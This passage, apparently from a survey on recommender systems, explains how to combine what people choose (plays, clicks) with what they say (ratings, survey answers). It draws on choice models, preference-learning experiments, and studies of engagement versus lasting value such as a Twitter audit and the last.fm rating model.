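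Follow-up questions are especially prone to this problem because they concern something the person has just chosen. In *Estimation on stated-preference experiments constructed from revealed-preference choices*, Train and Wilson (2008) studied surveys that base their questions on a respondent's actual choice, using data on how shippers send goods along the Columbia and Snake rivers. A shipper who uses barges might be asked, for example, whether he would still use them at a higher price. His choice suggests that barges have some advantage researchers can't see, such as a good relationship with the operator. If that advantage keeps him from switching, a standard model may underestimate how much he cares about price. Train and Wilson give an estimation method that accounts for the link between the questions and such hidden advantages, and conditions under which standard methods still work.

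The hidden factor might be the viewer's mood. If the service asks her about a clip one minute after it ends, the mood that led her to play it may also raise her opinion of it, so the model partly counts the mood twice. Asking the next morning reduces this double counting.

A service can reduce double counting by treating an autoplay run as one choice, or by adding a disturbance shared by all plays on the same evening to the model. Economists often use a mixed logit, in which tastes vary between people. If the model applies the same tastes to all of one person's answers, it accounts for some of the dependence between them. Brownstone, Bunch and Train, in *Joint mixed logit models of stated and revealed preferences for alternative-fuel vehicles*, fitted such models to the cars Californian households actually had and their stated preferences among petrol, electric, methanol and natural gas vehicles.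 The mixed models fitted better than plain logit. Hensher, Rose and Greene (2007), in *Combining RP and SP data*, warn of biases in the nested logit "trick", a popular shortcut for joint fitting, and contrast it with a mixed logit that allows for both repeated observations and differences in scale.

### Estimating the choice scale

The exchange rate can be estimated from data. Suppose another viewer, over many occasions, plays the documentary 73% of the time and says she prefers it 88% of the time. Under the logistic formula, 73% gives βₚ × d = 1 and 88% gives βₐ × d = 2. Whatever d is, βₐ / βₚ = 2, so her answers follow utility twice as closely as her plays.

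We can't determine d itself from the data, because halving d and doubling both scales would give the same percentages. Bierlaire notes in *Derivation of the logit model* that analysts commonly set the scale to 1 for this reason. With two sources, they fix one scale and estimate the other relative to it. In the worked example, setting βₚ = 1 and limiting d to −1, 0 and +1 fixed the unit of utility.

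Transport researchers call the ratio βₐ / βₚ the relative scale parameter and write it as μ. It falls between 0 and 1 if the survey answers are noisier than the trips. In *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990), Ben-Akiva and Morikawa proposed fitting trips and answers together, allowing for bias and random error in the answers. In the rail study, Morikawa and colleagues used the same time and cost coefficients for both sources and multiplied the survey utilities by μ. They chose the coefficients and μ together to maximise the sum of the two log-likelihoods (the logarithms of the probabilities of the observed trips and answers).

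They also describe how to fit the model in steps with ordinary software. An analyst fits the survey answers alone, uses the result to predict a utility for each actual travel option, and enters that prediction as a variable in the model of actual trips. The coefficient on that variable estimates 1/μ. The analyst can then rescale the survey data by μ and fit both sources together. The resulting estimates are less precise than those from fitting everything at once.

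The shared coefficients make the assumption of equal utilities testable. Suppose a viewer's plays imply that ten extra minutes lower a video's utility by 0.2 and that a favourite presenter raises it by 0.5. If her answers imply 0.4 and 1.0, both effects are doubled, and μ = 2 accounts for the difference. If they imply 0.1 and 1.0, no single μ fits, because length matters less relative to the presenter in her answers than in her plays.

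In the rail study, the estimate of μ was 1.33, not significantly different from 1, so there was no clear sign that the answers were noisier than the trips. The combined model valued an hour of business travel at about 560 yen, between the 400 yen from the survey and the 1,500 yen from actual trips. Morikawa and colleagues let the constants, which represent the general appeal of rail or bus apart from time and cost, differ between the two sources, and used those from actual trips for forecasting. They took the effect of more high-grade trains from the survey. The resulting forecast was that running 13 such trains a day would add about 290,000 rail trips a year, or 5%. The study did not compare this forecast with later ridership.

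The published figures also suggest that the two sources differed in more than their level of noise. The separately fitted models have a combined log-likelihood of −420.4, compared with −427.6 for the joint model. Twice the gap is 14.3, which exceeds the usual 5% threshold of 7.8 for the three extra constraints imposed by sharing coefficients. This test exaggerates the evidence because it treats 434 survey answers as independent, although at most 114 people gave them. Still, the result is a reason to check the joint model's fit before trusting a joint estimate that lies between two very different separate estimates.

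Choice scales can also vary between people. Bierlaire, in *Introduction to choice models*, gives the example of taxi drivers, who may know the available routes better than other motorists. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* allows people to differ both in what they value and in how randomly they choose, and compares this approach with simpler ones on ten data sets. But the two can be hard to distinguish. Davis, Burton and Kragt repeat other economists' warning that a model may attribute differences in preferences to scale, or the reverse. A viewer who picks documentaries only slightly more than half the time may have a weak preference for them, or a strong one that she often fails to act on. The ratio between her choice and answer scales is easier to estimate because her choices and answers share the same utilities.

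A model can also treat βₐ as unknown and learn it along with the utilities. In the worked example, suppose βₐ is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4. After the viewer's answer, those probabilities become 0.40, 0.32 and 0.27. Her answer went against most of her plays, which is more likely if her answers are noisy, so the model gives them slightly less weight. This is sensible if she answered by mistake. But if she keeps giving the same answer because her plays don't reflect what she values, the model may wrongly treat the conflict as noise.

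### What happens when β is wrong

Ghosal and colleagues tested how a wrong β affects robots learning a simulated person's preferences. The robots moved through a grid of cells whose colours determined how much the person valued each route. Each robot received five pieces of feedback, all of the same kind, and used them to weigh 1,000 possible sets of preferences. One robot assumed β = 1. Another estimated β from feedback on four practice tasks where it already knew the preferences, and a third had the true value. When the feedback was very noisy, the robot that estimated β chose much better routes than the one that assumed 1, and did about as well as the one with the true value.

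Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If a person never makes mistakes, her true preferences remain among the best explanations whatever β the robot assumes. If she makes a mistake, the likelihood of her true preferences falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Suppose the viewer in the worked example prefers the clip and named the documentary by mistake. Assuming βₐ = 1 lowers the probability of her true preference from 0.58 to 0.40, but assuming βₐ = 4 lowers it to 0.04. If her answers are very reliable and the service assumes βₐ = 1, it learns more slowly but is less likely to become confident in the wrong conclusion.

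Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side when β is uncertain. This advice suits a single source better than two. If the service sets both scales too low by the same factor, the relative weight of plays and answers stays the same and the model's conclusions only become less certain. If it sets only the answers' scale too low, the plays get too much weight. A related problem appeared in another of their simulations, where a robot could ask for demonstrations (true β of 0.1), comparisons (10) or stops (1). Assuming a β of 1 for all three made it underrate comparisons, and it learned worse mainly because it chose its requests badly.

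People also make systematic mistakes, which no value of β describes exactly. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, people who focused on the most intense moments, and people who were too optimistic or pessimistic. Estimating β improved learning for the first two groups but not the third. Even when it helped, a robot that estimated β often did much worse than one given the exact bias. With extreme short-sightedness, the formula fitted the simulated behaviour closely, but many different preferences fitted equally well, so the robot could not work out which were correct. The same problem could arise with a viewer who chooses whatever is instantly rewarding.

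They then ran a small study in which seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. For each goal, they estimated β from the other four goals. Using this estimate instead of setting β to 1 improved learning from demonstrations and made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped particularly when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons.

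The researchers had assigned the goals, so they knew which preferences people were trying to express. A video service can't do this, because asking a viewer to act as if she loved documentaries would show how well she pretends, not how closely her usual plays follow her tastes. Ghosal and colleagues say one could estimate β without knowing the preferences by averaging over possible preferences, but their experiments did not test this. The questions a service repeats to check consistency would supply some of the necessary information.

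### Joint fitting and averaging

A service could instead train one model on plays and another on answers, then average their predictions. This is simpler, but it ignores the amount of data behind each model. If 400 plays imply a difference of −1 and four answers imply +1, a plain average gives 0 because it weights the two sources equally. The models may also use different units for utility, in which case the one with larger numbers dominates the average.

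Metz and colleagues trained a separate model on each of their six types of simulated feedback, then used the average of the six models to train simulated robots. In one running task, the robot did as well as with the best single model. In a two-legged walking task, it did no better than with a typical single model, and sometimes worse. They also tried giving more weight to models with higher estimated certainty, but note that those estimates may have been inaccurate. Their noise tests support using a separate β for each kind of feedback, because as noise increased, the models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than the one trained on descriptions of features.

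*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) fits one model to four types of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. Earlier methods often added up a separate error score for each type, and the designer had to decide how much each score should count, with no obvious right answer for, say, one demonstration and 25 comparisons. MAVRL instead gives each type its own likelihood, using Bradley–Terry for comparisons and ordered logit for ratings, and adds the log-likelihoods without further weights. A neural network estimates the utility of each action and how uncertain that estimate is.

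This removes the weights between sources, but the designer still has to choose or infer each β. The researchers also tuned two other weights, which control how closely the model keeps to its prior and how well its utilities agree with its estimates of long-term value. In the main experiments, a computer generated the feedback using known noise levels, so the model had the right β from the start, which it wouldn't have with real viewers.

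Baur and colleagues scored each method by training a simulated agent on the learned utilities. An agent that acts at random scores 0, and one trained on the true utilities scores about 100.

| Simulated task | Best single type | Average of separate models | One model for all four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84 (stops) | 55 | 100 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 95 (demonstrations) | 94 | 100 |
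| Grid with a trap | 78 (comparisons) | 47 | 95 |
| Lunar lander | 116 (demonstrations) | 60 | 94 |

The joint model beat averaging in all four tasks, by a wide margin in three. Its advantage over the best single type is less convincing because it had more feedback in total. When the researchers gave every version 64 pieces of feedback, the model with all four types scored 62, 53 and 46 on the three grids, while the best single type scored 62, 70 and 75. Spreading the feedback over four types apparently left too little of the useful ones.

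Some pairs did much better with the same amount of feedback. Demonstrations and ratings together scored 99 on the cliff grid and 88 on the sparse one, but only 56 on the grid with the trap, where comparisons alone scored 75. This pair most resembles a service that combines behaviour with satisfaction ratings. However, the same amount of feedback does not mean equal effort, because a whole demonstration counts as one piece of feedback even though it contains many actions.

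Baur and colleagues also tested the model with badly wrong values of β. In one test, the simulated person answered comparisons almost at random, with a true β of 0.01, while the model assumed 5. The joint model, which also used the other three types of feedback, kept at least 90% of its score on the cliff and sparse grids. Bad demonstrations did much more damage. When their true β was 0.1 and the model assumed 10, it kept only 38% of its score on the cliff grid and 50% on the sparse one. Plays are a video service's nearest equivalent to demonstrations, and they far outnumber the answers. If the service assumes that plays follow utility much more closely than they do, a few good answers are unlikely to correct the model.

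## When choices and answers disagree

Suppose a viewer plays comedy most nights but praises documentaries every time the service asks. The noise in the choice formula can't explain such a consistent difference. A model with one set of utilities will produce a compromise that may describe neither her plays nor her answers. To model her preferences better, the service has to find out why her plays and answers differ.

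### Causes of conflict

The viewer may play clips on impulse, choosing one with a funny thumbnail over the documentary she meant to watch. She may play them out of habit, opening the comedy row every night without considering what is in it. Or she may have poor information, and skip documentaries because their descriptions don't show how good they are.

The problem may also lie in her answers. She may be flattering herself, or giving a hypothetical answer about programmes she has never tried. Finally, her circumstances may have changed between the play and the question, in which case both can be accurate. A service could test for each cause:

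| Cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse | On random days, let her pick the evening's programme in the morning | She picks documentaries in advance but clips on the spot |
| Habit | Change what is in the comedy row | She opens the same row whether its contents are good or bad |
| Poor information | Add trailers to a random half of the documentaries | She plays more of the ones with trailers |
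| Flattering self-report | Let a random half of viewers answer anonymously | The anonymous group praises documentaries less |
| Hypothetical answers | Ask before and after she watches | Her praise fades once she has seen the programme |
| Changed circumstances | Compare plays and answers from the same kind of evening | The conflict disappears on each kind of evening |

Some of these results have more than one explanation. If the viewer picks a documentary in the morning and a clip at night, she may have given in to impulse, or she may not have known how tired she would be. Her opinion the next day helps to separate the two, since she is more likely to regret an impulse than a sensible change of plan. Conflicts caused by poor information and by hypothetical answers both shrink with experience, but it is her plays that change in the first case and her answers in the second. The anonymous survey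 can show only how common flattery is among viewers, because the service can't link an anonymous answer to her.

Film rentals provide some evidence of impulse. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) cites a study of the DVD service Quickflix that compared the order in which customers rented films with the order in which they returned them. The two orders differed, so customers did not always watch films in the order they had rented them.

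### Why longer sessions can mean less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host refills the bowl, although the guest may have hoped someone would take it away. In the paper's model of a person scrolling through a feed, an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2" share control, and system 2's preferences count as the person's real ones. The platform in the model aims to make people happy but has data only on their behaviour.

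Suppose that after each video there is a probability q that the viewer wants another. The videos she wants have an average value of a, and W is the value of whatever she would do instead. Each video also has a probability p of hooking system 1, which makes her continue whether or not she wants to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. On average,

session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

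utility = (a − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the videos she wants. The second covers the ones she watches afterwards because she can't stop, which give her no value and each reduce her utility by W. She can foresee this, so she doesn't open the app if her average utility would be negative.

With a = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give:

| Content | q | p | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Session length | Utility |
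|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as she will accept | 0.8 | 0.83 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Sessions in both middle rows last 8 videos, so a platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart, although one is worth four times as much to her as the other. If the platform keeps making its videos more moreish, her sessions lengthen until her utility reaches zero, and then she quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that produces the longest sessions always leaves the person with zero utility.

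Moreishness isn't always harmful, because what appeals to system 1 may also be more enjoyable. Suppose the average value of a video rises with its moreishness, so that a = 2 + p. Starting from the first row, her utility then rises from 5 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55 and reaches zero only at about p = 0.9, so a platform that removed all moreishness would make her worse off.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways a platform could detect moreishness. It can ask people how much time they wanted to spend and compare the answer with how much they did spend. In the model, the difference is p / (1 − p), so three unwanted videos per session imply that p is 0.75. It can also suggest a break, which should make little difference to people who still want to watch but should help those who are watching only because the videos are moreish to stop. Finally, it can check whether sessions are getting longer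 while fewer people visit, or whether more people are choosing to add breaks to their own feeds. Regretted time is useful for diagnosis but is a poor target, because it is also zero for people who never open the app.

Another suggestion is to survey people after sessions of different lengths. If p is greater than q, longer sessions eventually bring lower utility. But this check can miss a serious problem. In the table's third row, p is slightly below q, so in the model longer sessions still bring slightly higher utility, even though the viewer has lost three of her five units to moreishness. A positive correlation between satisfaction and session length therefore doesn't show that the content is harmless.

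The model is a theory of impulse that Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit to data. It doesn't cover habit well, because it treats the pull of each video as independent of what the person watched last week. They note that formal models of addiction also include the effect of past consumption on later utility.

Engagement can also be a poor guide when people have no inner conflict. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) assume that people always choose the option with the highest utility for them. In their model, most people prefer popular items, while a few get great value from niche ones. Engagement counts every choice equally, however much the person values it, so when these enthusiasts are rare, a platform can maximise engagement by never showing niche items. It then never finds out who would have loved them. A policy that started with a mixture and adapted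 to people's choices lowered engagement by 1.2% and raised utility by 51.1%, for a platform that valued each future period at 90% of the one before. The model is stylised, but it shows that when a viewer plays a lot and reports little satisfaction, the reason may be that the service has never shown her what she would like most, rather than that she is acting on impulse.

### Separating lasting value from temptation

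If impulse is the cause, the service needs two numbers for each video instead of one utility. Anwar and colleagues call these enrichment (u), the lasting value the viewer gets from the video, and temptation (v), the video's immediate appeal. Her choices and ratings both depend on a mixture of the two, but Anwar and colleagues assume that ratings depend more on u than choices do, because people think more carefully when they rate.

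Suppose that her choices give u a weight of 0.25 and v a weight of 0.75, and that her ratings reverse these weights. A comedy clip has a choice score of 0.7 and a rating score of 0.4, so

0.25u + 0.75v = 0.7

0.75u + 0.25v = 0.4

Adding the equations gives u + v = 1.1, and subtracting the first from the second gives u − v = −0.6. Therefore u = 0.25 and v = 0.85, so the clip is very tempting but still has some value.

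Now suppose her ratings in fact weight u and v equally. The second equation becomes 0.5u + 0.5v = 0.4, and the solution is u = −0.2 and v = 1.0. The scores are the same, but the clip's lasting value has gone from positive to negative.

This difference can change the recommendation. Suppose a gardening programme scores 0.2 for both choice and rating. Because the two scores are equal, its u is 0.2 under either set of weights. A service maximising lasting value would rank the clip above the gardening programme under the first set of weights and below it under the second. We can't tell from the choice and rating scores which weights are right, which is a version of the limit that Armstrong and Mindermann proved for behaviour.

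If choices and ratings used the same weights, u and v could not be determined. The two equations would have the same left-hand side, so scores of 0.7 and 0.4 would contradict each other, and matching scores would fix only one weighted sum of u and v. If the weights are merely similar, small errors in the scores can cause large errors in the estimates. When u has a weight of 0.45 in choices and 0.55 in ratings, an error of 0.05 in the rating score changes the estimate of u by about 0.28, compared with 0.075 when the weights are 0.25 and 0.75.

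In practice, Anwar and colleagues estimate the weights along with u and v, using data on many people and items. To do this, they assume that a few hidden features of each person and item determine both u and v. They also assume that the service can convert a rating into a score on the model's scale, and that it knows, perhaps from a short survey, how much lasting value people get on average from whatever they do elsewhere.

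The service needs to know about those alternatives because recommending a worthy programme achieves nothing if the viewer ignores it. One of the paper's three authors once rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, kept the DVD for four months and returned it unwatched. He or she finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do. Anwar and colleagues therefore score each recommendation by the lasting value of what the person would end up doing:

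expected value = P(she chooses it) × u + P(she does something else) × average u of the alternatives

Suppose a documentary has u = 0.9 but only a 10% chance that she will choose it, while a science show has u = 0.6 and a 60% chance. If she would otherwise scroll through gossip worth 0.1, recommending the documentary has an expected value of 0.18 and recommending the science show 0.40. If she would otherwise get an early night worth 0.8, the values are 0.81 for the documentary and 0.68 for the science show. In that case the service should recommend the documentary, mainly because she will probably ignore it and go to bed, which is worth more than watching the science show.

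Anwar and colleagues tested this rule on 1,000 simulated people and 250 items. In the simulation, u had a weight of about 0.25 in choices and 0.75 in ratings. After 25 rounds of random recommendations, each method recommended items for 50 rounds. The rule produced more lasting value than recommending by choices, ratings, u alone or v alone, whether the platform was more or less enriching than the alternatives. It still did so when it had to estimate u and v from past data. However, the simulated people behaved exactly as the method assumes, so the result shows only that the method works if its model of temptation is right.

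A second test used real film ratings from the MovieLens website. MovieLens doesn't record which films people were shown or which they chose, so Anwar and colleagues constructed that information. They treated each sampled rating as a choice made at that time, and used a ratings-based recommender to generate the other films the person might have been shown. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. From these data they estimated each film's temptation, then simulated further choices. Their method again outperformed the alternatives, but no real person had chosen between the recommendations, so this test also provides evidence only about the model, not about film viewers.

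### Anchoring the model with a trusted signal

The weights can't come from the scores, so the designer needs other information to set them. One possibility is an anchor, a signal whose relation to value the designer is willing to assume. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) applied this approach to Twitter's notifications, using three days of data on millions of users. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, and they assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

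A button for marking notifications as unwanted can help to interpret other behaviour, such as clicks. Suppose, as an invented example, that people press it on 2% of the notifications they don't value and on none of those they do. If they press it on 1.4% of the notifications they clicked, then 70% of those must have been unwanted, and a click looks like a bad sign. But people often have to open a notification before they can judge it. If clicking raises the press rate for unwanted notifications to 4%, the same 1.4% implies that only 35% of the clicked notifications were unwanted and 65% were valued.

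The real model faced the same problem. Milli and colleagues compared three versions, which gave these probabilities that a person valued a notification after each behaviour:

| Behaviour | All behaviours treated as independent, given value | Prerequisites included, but no link from clicking or opening to the button | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watched the video | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
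| Replied | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |

The model started from a 0.5 probability that the person valued a notification, so the second version implied that clicking on the notification or watching its video made this less likely. Adding the link reversed that conclusion. Researchers who use an anchor still need to understand behaviour, because a mistake about what leads people to press the button affects every other estimate.

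The method also assumes that the button is the last step, so that pressing it doesn't cause any other behaviour. A press must mean the same thing whether or not the person clicked first. To estimate how people behave when they do and don't value a notification, Milli and colleagues compared notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm. They assumed that none of the random notifications had value and half of the chosen ones did, an approach they describe as rough. Their main evidence is that the full model's results look sensible, with a reply counting for more than a click. They suggest checking the results against surveys of what people value, but don't report doing so.

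The choice of anchor also needs evidence. Milli and colleagues point out that people used Twitter's "favorite" button to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation, so even this seemingly obvious sign of value could mean something else. If the video service used "not interested" as an anchor, it should first ask some viewers why they pressed it.

### Using answers to sort people

Méango and colleagues use people's answers to identify those of the same type, then look at what those people actually do. This method doesn't require the answers to be accurate.

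Suppose a video service wants to know whether putting a documentary at the top of the screen leads more people to play it. Of its 100 viewers, half say they would almost certainly play a documentary and half say they probably would. Both groups exaggerate, but the first is keener. The service already puts documentaries at the top for 40 viewers in the keener group and 10 in the other.

| | Documentary at the top | Documentary lower down |
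|---|---|---|
| Keen viewers who play it | 20 of 40 (50%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Other viewers who play it | 2 of 10 (20%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| All viewers who play it | 22 of 50 (44%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |

Among viewers who gave the same answers, the top position raises plays by 10 percentage points in each group. Without grouping viewers by their answers, the effect seems to be 28 points, mostly because keen viewers are more likely to get the top position. Both groups overstated their probabilities, but this doesn't matter because the method never uses them as forecasts.

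Méango and colleagues applied this idea to the American survey of older workers, estimating how much poor health raises the chance of being out of work two years later. The table gives three estimates in percentage points:

| Age in 2016 | Actual choices alone | Answers taken at face value | Actual choices, comparing people with similar answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (50–65) | 15.8 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
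| 50–59 | 18.2 | 24.0 | 16.3 |
| 60–65 | 10.8 | 24.9 | 11.6 |

Combining people's answers with their actual choices changed the estimate from choices alone by only 2 points, whereas taking the answers literally raised it by more than 8. The answers were most exaggerated among people close to retirement age, who gave themselves a 54% chance of being out of work in poor health, compared with an estimate of 36% from actual choices. The combined estimate for this group is based on only 242 people and has a standard error of 9.2 points, so it is compatible with no effect.

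The answers did contain useful information about people's types. Those who later reported fair or poor health had given lower chances of working in every scenario, typically by 5 to 7 points. Even when Méango and colleagues treated the answers and the choices as separate samples that couldn't be linked person by person, they could still place the effect between about 4 and 23 points. This could help a service that uses anonymous surveys to get honest answers.

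The method can fail if people with little taste for work try to look good by giving the same answers as keen workers, because the answers then no longer separate the two types. The method also requires a person's type to stay the same between the survey and the choice, so it can't handle a real change of mind. Méango and colleagues add that although the combined estimate is similar to the one from choices alone, this doesn't prove that the answers captured everything relevant.

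The method is good for predicting what the viewer would do if the service changed her screen. But it can't show whether the change would make her better off, because it treats her actions as the outcome to explain.

### What an audit of Twitter found

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) is an audit that compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with people's own judgements. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

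Overall, people rated tweets selected by the algorithm only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets. They rated the political tweets it selected 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political tweets. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger and left people feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents.

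Internal experiments at Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent and stated preference supported different conclusions about politics. The audit is weaker evidence about conflict within a person, because it recorded participants' opinions of their tweets, but the evidence on time spent came from other users. It also can't separate impulse from the other causes, since some people may have read angry tweets eagerly and regretted it, while others may have said they didn't want tweets that they were glad to have read. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and each judged about twenty tweets, which may have tired them.

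The researchers then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, and contained less hostility between political groups. Partisanship fell mainly because people had removed tweets from the other side. Hostility fell mostly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The choice of groups seems to matter, since an earlier study of Facebook found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own group when the groups were races or religions.

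Each person's pool was small, and the algorithm had selected about half of it. People might have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents if the pool had contained more of them. Milli and colleagues also tested a version that, when a person wanted two tweets equally, favoured the one less hostile to the other side. This version greatly reduced such hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side, but the improvement came from a goal the researchers added rather than from the participants' answers.

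### Which source should decide

One argument for following choices is that people have to give something up to make them. The viewer spends an evening watching comedy, but she can praise documentaries without giving up any time. The older workers' answers show how far people's claims can exceed what they do. Following answers also gives power to whoever writes the questions, since the wording can change the result. The viewer's choices may also be a better guide to what is good for her than her opinions are. She may need comedy after a hard day, and her praise for documentaries may reflect somebody else's idea of good taste.

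The argument for following reflective answers is that choices record quick reactions that the person may not endorse. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that behavioural data over-represent these reactions because they are more frequent than considered judgements and more alike across people, which also makes them easier to predict. A model that predicts the viewer's plays well may therefore have learned mostly what catches her attention. Lerman recommends asking people directly about their longer-term values. Her position paper presents no new experiment. The Twitter audit is also a reason for caution, because its participants seem to have kept some of their hostility to the other side even when they had time to think.

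Recommendations can also change both people's choices and their answers. Lerman describes a loop in which behaviour trains the algorithm, the algorithm decides what people see, and what they see shapes their later behaviour. If the service has shown the viewer little but comedy for a year, she may play and praise more of it than she would have otherwise. Agreement between her choices and answers then doesn't show that she would have developed the same taste if the service had shown her more variety.

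Another objection to following reflective answers is that it is paternalistic, because the service would steer the viewer away from what she chooses for herself. Anwar and colleagues reply that their system adds no moral aims of its own and only uncovers preferences that temptation hides. They argue that every recommender has to decide whether to serve a person's impulsive or reflective side, so following clicks isn't neutral either. They also suggest letting people choose at the start between their system and one that maximises engagement. If people really have two selves, they expect them to choose the system that serves lasting value.

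The point about neutrality is convincing, but the sign-up choice is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone comparing two systems in advance is likely to be in a reflective mood, so the test records her reflective self's view of which of her two selves should be in charge. The system also doesn't simply uncover a hidden preference, since the clip's lasting value was positive or negative depending on the weights. If the service chooses those weights without telling the viewer, its judgement of what is good for her can be mistaken for her own.

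Knowing why a viewer's choices and answers conflict often removes the need to pick one over the other. Suppose she says she prefers documentaries but mostly plays short clips. If adding trailers leads her to play more documentaries, the service should discount what she played before the trailers were available. If she stops praising documentaries after watching a few, her earlier plays were the better guide. If she likes clips on weeknights and documentaries on Sundays, the service can recommend each at the time she prefers it.

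Impulse is harder to handle because a check can show that she regrets watching the clips, but not how much that regret should count against the pleasure. The service could give her a setting that controls this balance, explain it, and let her change it at any time. It could offer the setting once on an evening when she is tired and once on a free morning. If she chooses the same balance both times, the service has a good reason to use it. If she doesn't, it could ask whether she wants different settings for different times of day.

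## Using a few answers to predict many preferences

Most people never answer enough questions for a service to model them from their answers alone. On the video platform Kuaishou, a questionnaire appears on about 0.5% of video views, and people respond to fewer than 2% of these questionnaires, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. That is less than one answer for every 10,000 views. To predict what a viewer would say about the other videos, a service has to use other people's answers and its records of behaviour.

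### Partial pooling

Suppose 60% of all answers about documentaries are favourable, and the viewer has given four answers, all favourable. If the service relies only on her answers, it will predict that she likes every documentary, which is too much to conclude from four. If it uses only the 60% figure, it ignores her answers. Partial pooling gives an estimate between 60% and 100%, which moves closer to her own record as she answers more questions.

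The calculation starts with a prior for her chance of giving a favourable answer. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and an average of a / (a + b). Each favourable answer adds 1 to a, and each unfavourable one adds 1 to b. With a Beta(6,4) prior, the estimate starts at 60%. After four favourable answers it is

(6 + 4) / (6 + 4 + 4) = 10 / 14 = 71%

The prior counts as much as ten answers, so her four answers move the estimate only part of the way towards her own rate. If she eventually gives 40 answers, 36 of them favourable, the estimate reaches 84%, fairly close to her own rate of 90%.

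How much the prior should count depends on how much people differ from each other:

| Prior | Assumption about people | Estimate after four favourable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(60,40) | Nearly everyone is close to 60% | 62% |
| Beta(6,4) | People differ moderately | 71% |
| Beta(0.6,0.4) | Most people like almost all documentaries or almost none | 92% |

A service can choose between these priors by looking at people who have answered several times. If many people each gave ten answers and all had the same 60% chance of a favourable answer, their observed rates would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Under Beta(6,4), the standard deviation would be about 21 points. People who answer ten surveys may be unusual, so the service also needs to weight this comparison for nonresponse.

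The prior can also differ from person to person. If people who finish most of the documentaries they start give favourable answers 80% of the time, the service can use 80% as the starting point for a new viewer who also finishes most of them. The service then needs a model that predicts answers from behaviour.

### From play counts to ratings

An early model of this kind comes from Parra, Karatzoglou and colleagues (2011), in *Implicit Feedback Recommendation via Implicit-to-Explicit Ordinal Logistic Regression Mapping*. They asked 114 users of the music service last.fm to rate albums they had played, and collected about 10,000 ratings from 1 to 5. They then fitted an ordered logit with an extra term for each person:

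log odds of a rating of k or lower = αₖ + effects of listening behaviour + g

Here αₖ sets the threshold for each rating, and g describes how strictly the person rates. This is a mixed-effects model because listening behaviour has the same effects for everyone, while g varies from person to person. The model assumes that the values of g follow a normal distribution centred on zero. This produces partial pooling, in which the estimate of a person's g stays close to zero when she has given few ratings and reflects her own habits more as she gives more.

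Suppose the model gives an average listener a 40% chance of rating an album 3 or lower. For a stricter listener with g = 1, the odds are 2.7 times as high, which raises the chance to 64%. For someone who has never rated anything, the best guess is g = 0.

People gave higher ratings to albums they had played more often. How recently they had played an album, and how popular it was overall, had no clear effect alone but changed the effect of the play count. Parra and colleagues conclude that play counts can indicate preference directly, and that a low count can indicate dislike if the items are comparable and the counts vary enough. This conclusion challenges Hu and colleagues' approach, which treated the amount of viewing only as a measure of confidence.

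The personal term corrects for how strictly a listener rates, but not for differences in taste. It raises or lowers all of her predicted ratings together, so it can't change which album the model ranks first for her. One listener may replay an album because she loves it, and another because it makes good background music. To represent that difference, the model would also have to let the effect of the play count vary between people.

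Parra and colleagues then applied the method to 2,549 listeners for whom they had play counts but no ratings. They predicted ratings from the counts and used these ratings in Hu and colleagues' recommender. They scored the recommendations by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant albums appear nearer the top of the list. The predicted ratings scored 0.122, compared with 0.101 for raw play counts. But the logarithm of the play counts, which counts 100 plays about twice as much as 10, scored 0.123 without using any ratings.

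The test could not show the main advantage of the 10,000 ratings, so they may be more useful than this small benefit suggests. It counted an album as relevant if the listener had played it at least once, so a method would not have scored higher for better predicting which albums the listener enjoyed. Parra and colleagues wonder whether this definition biased their results.

### How a proxy model works

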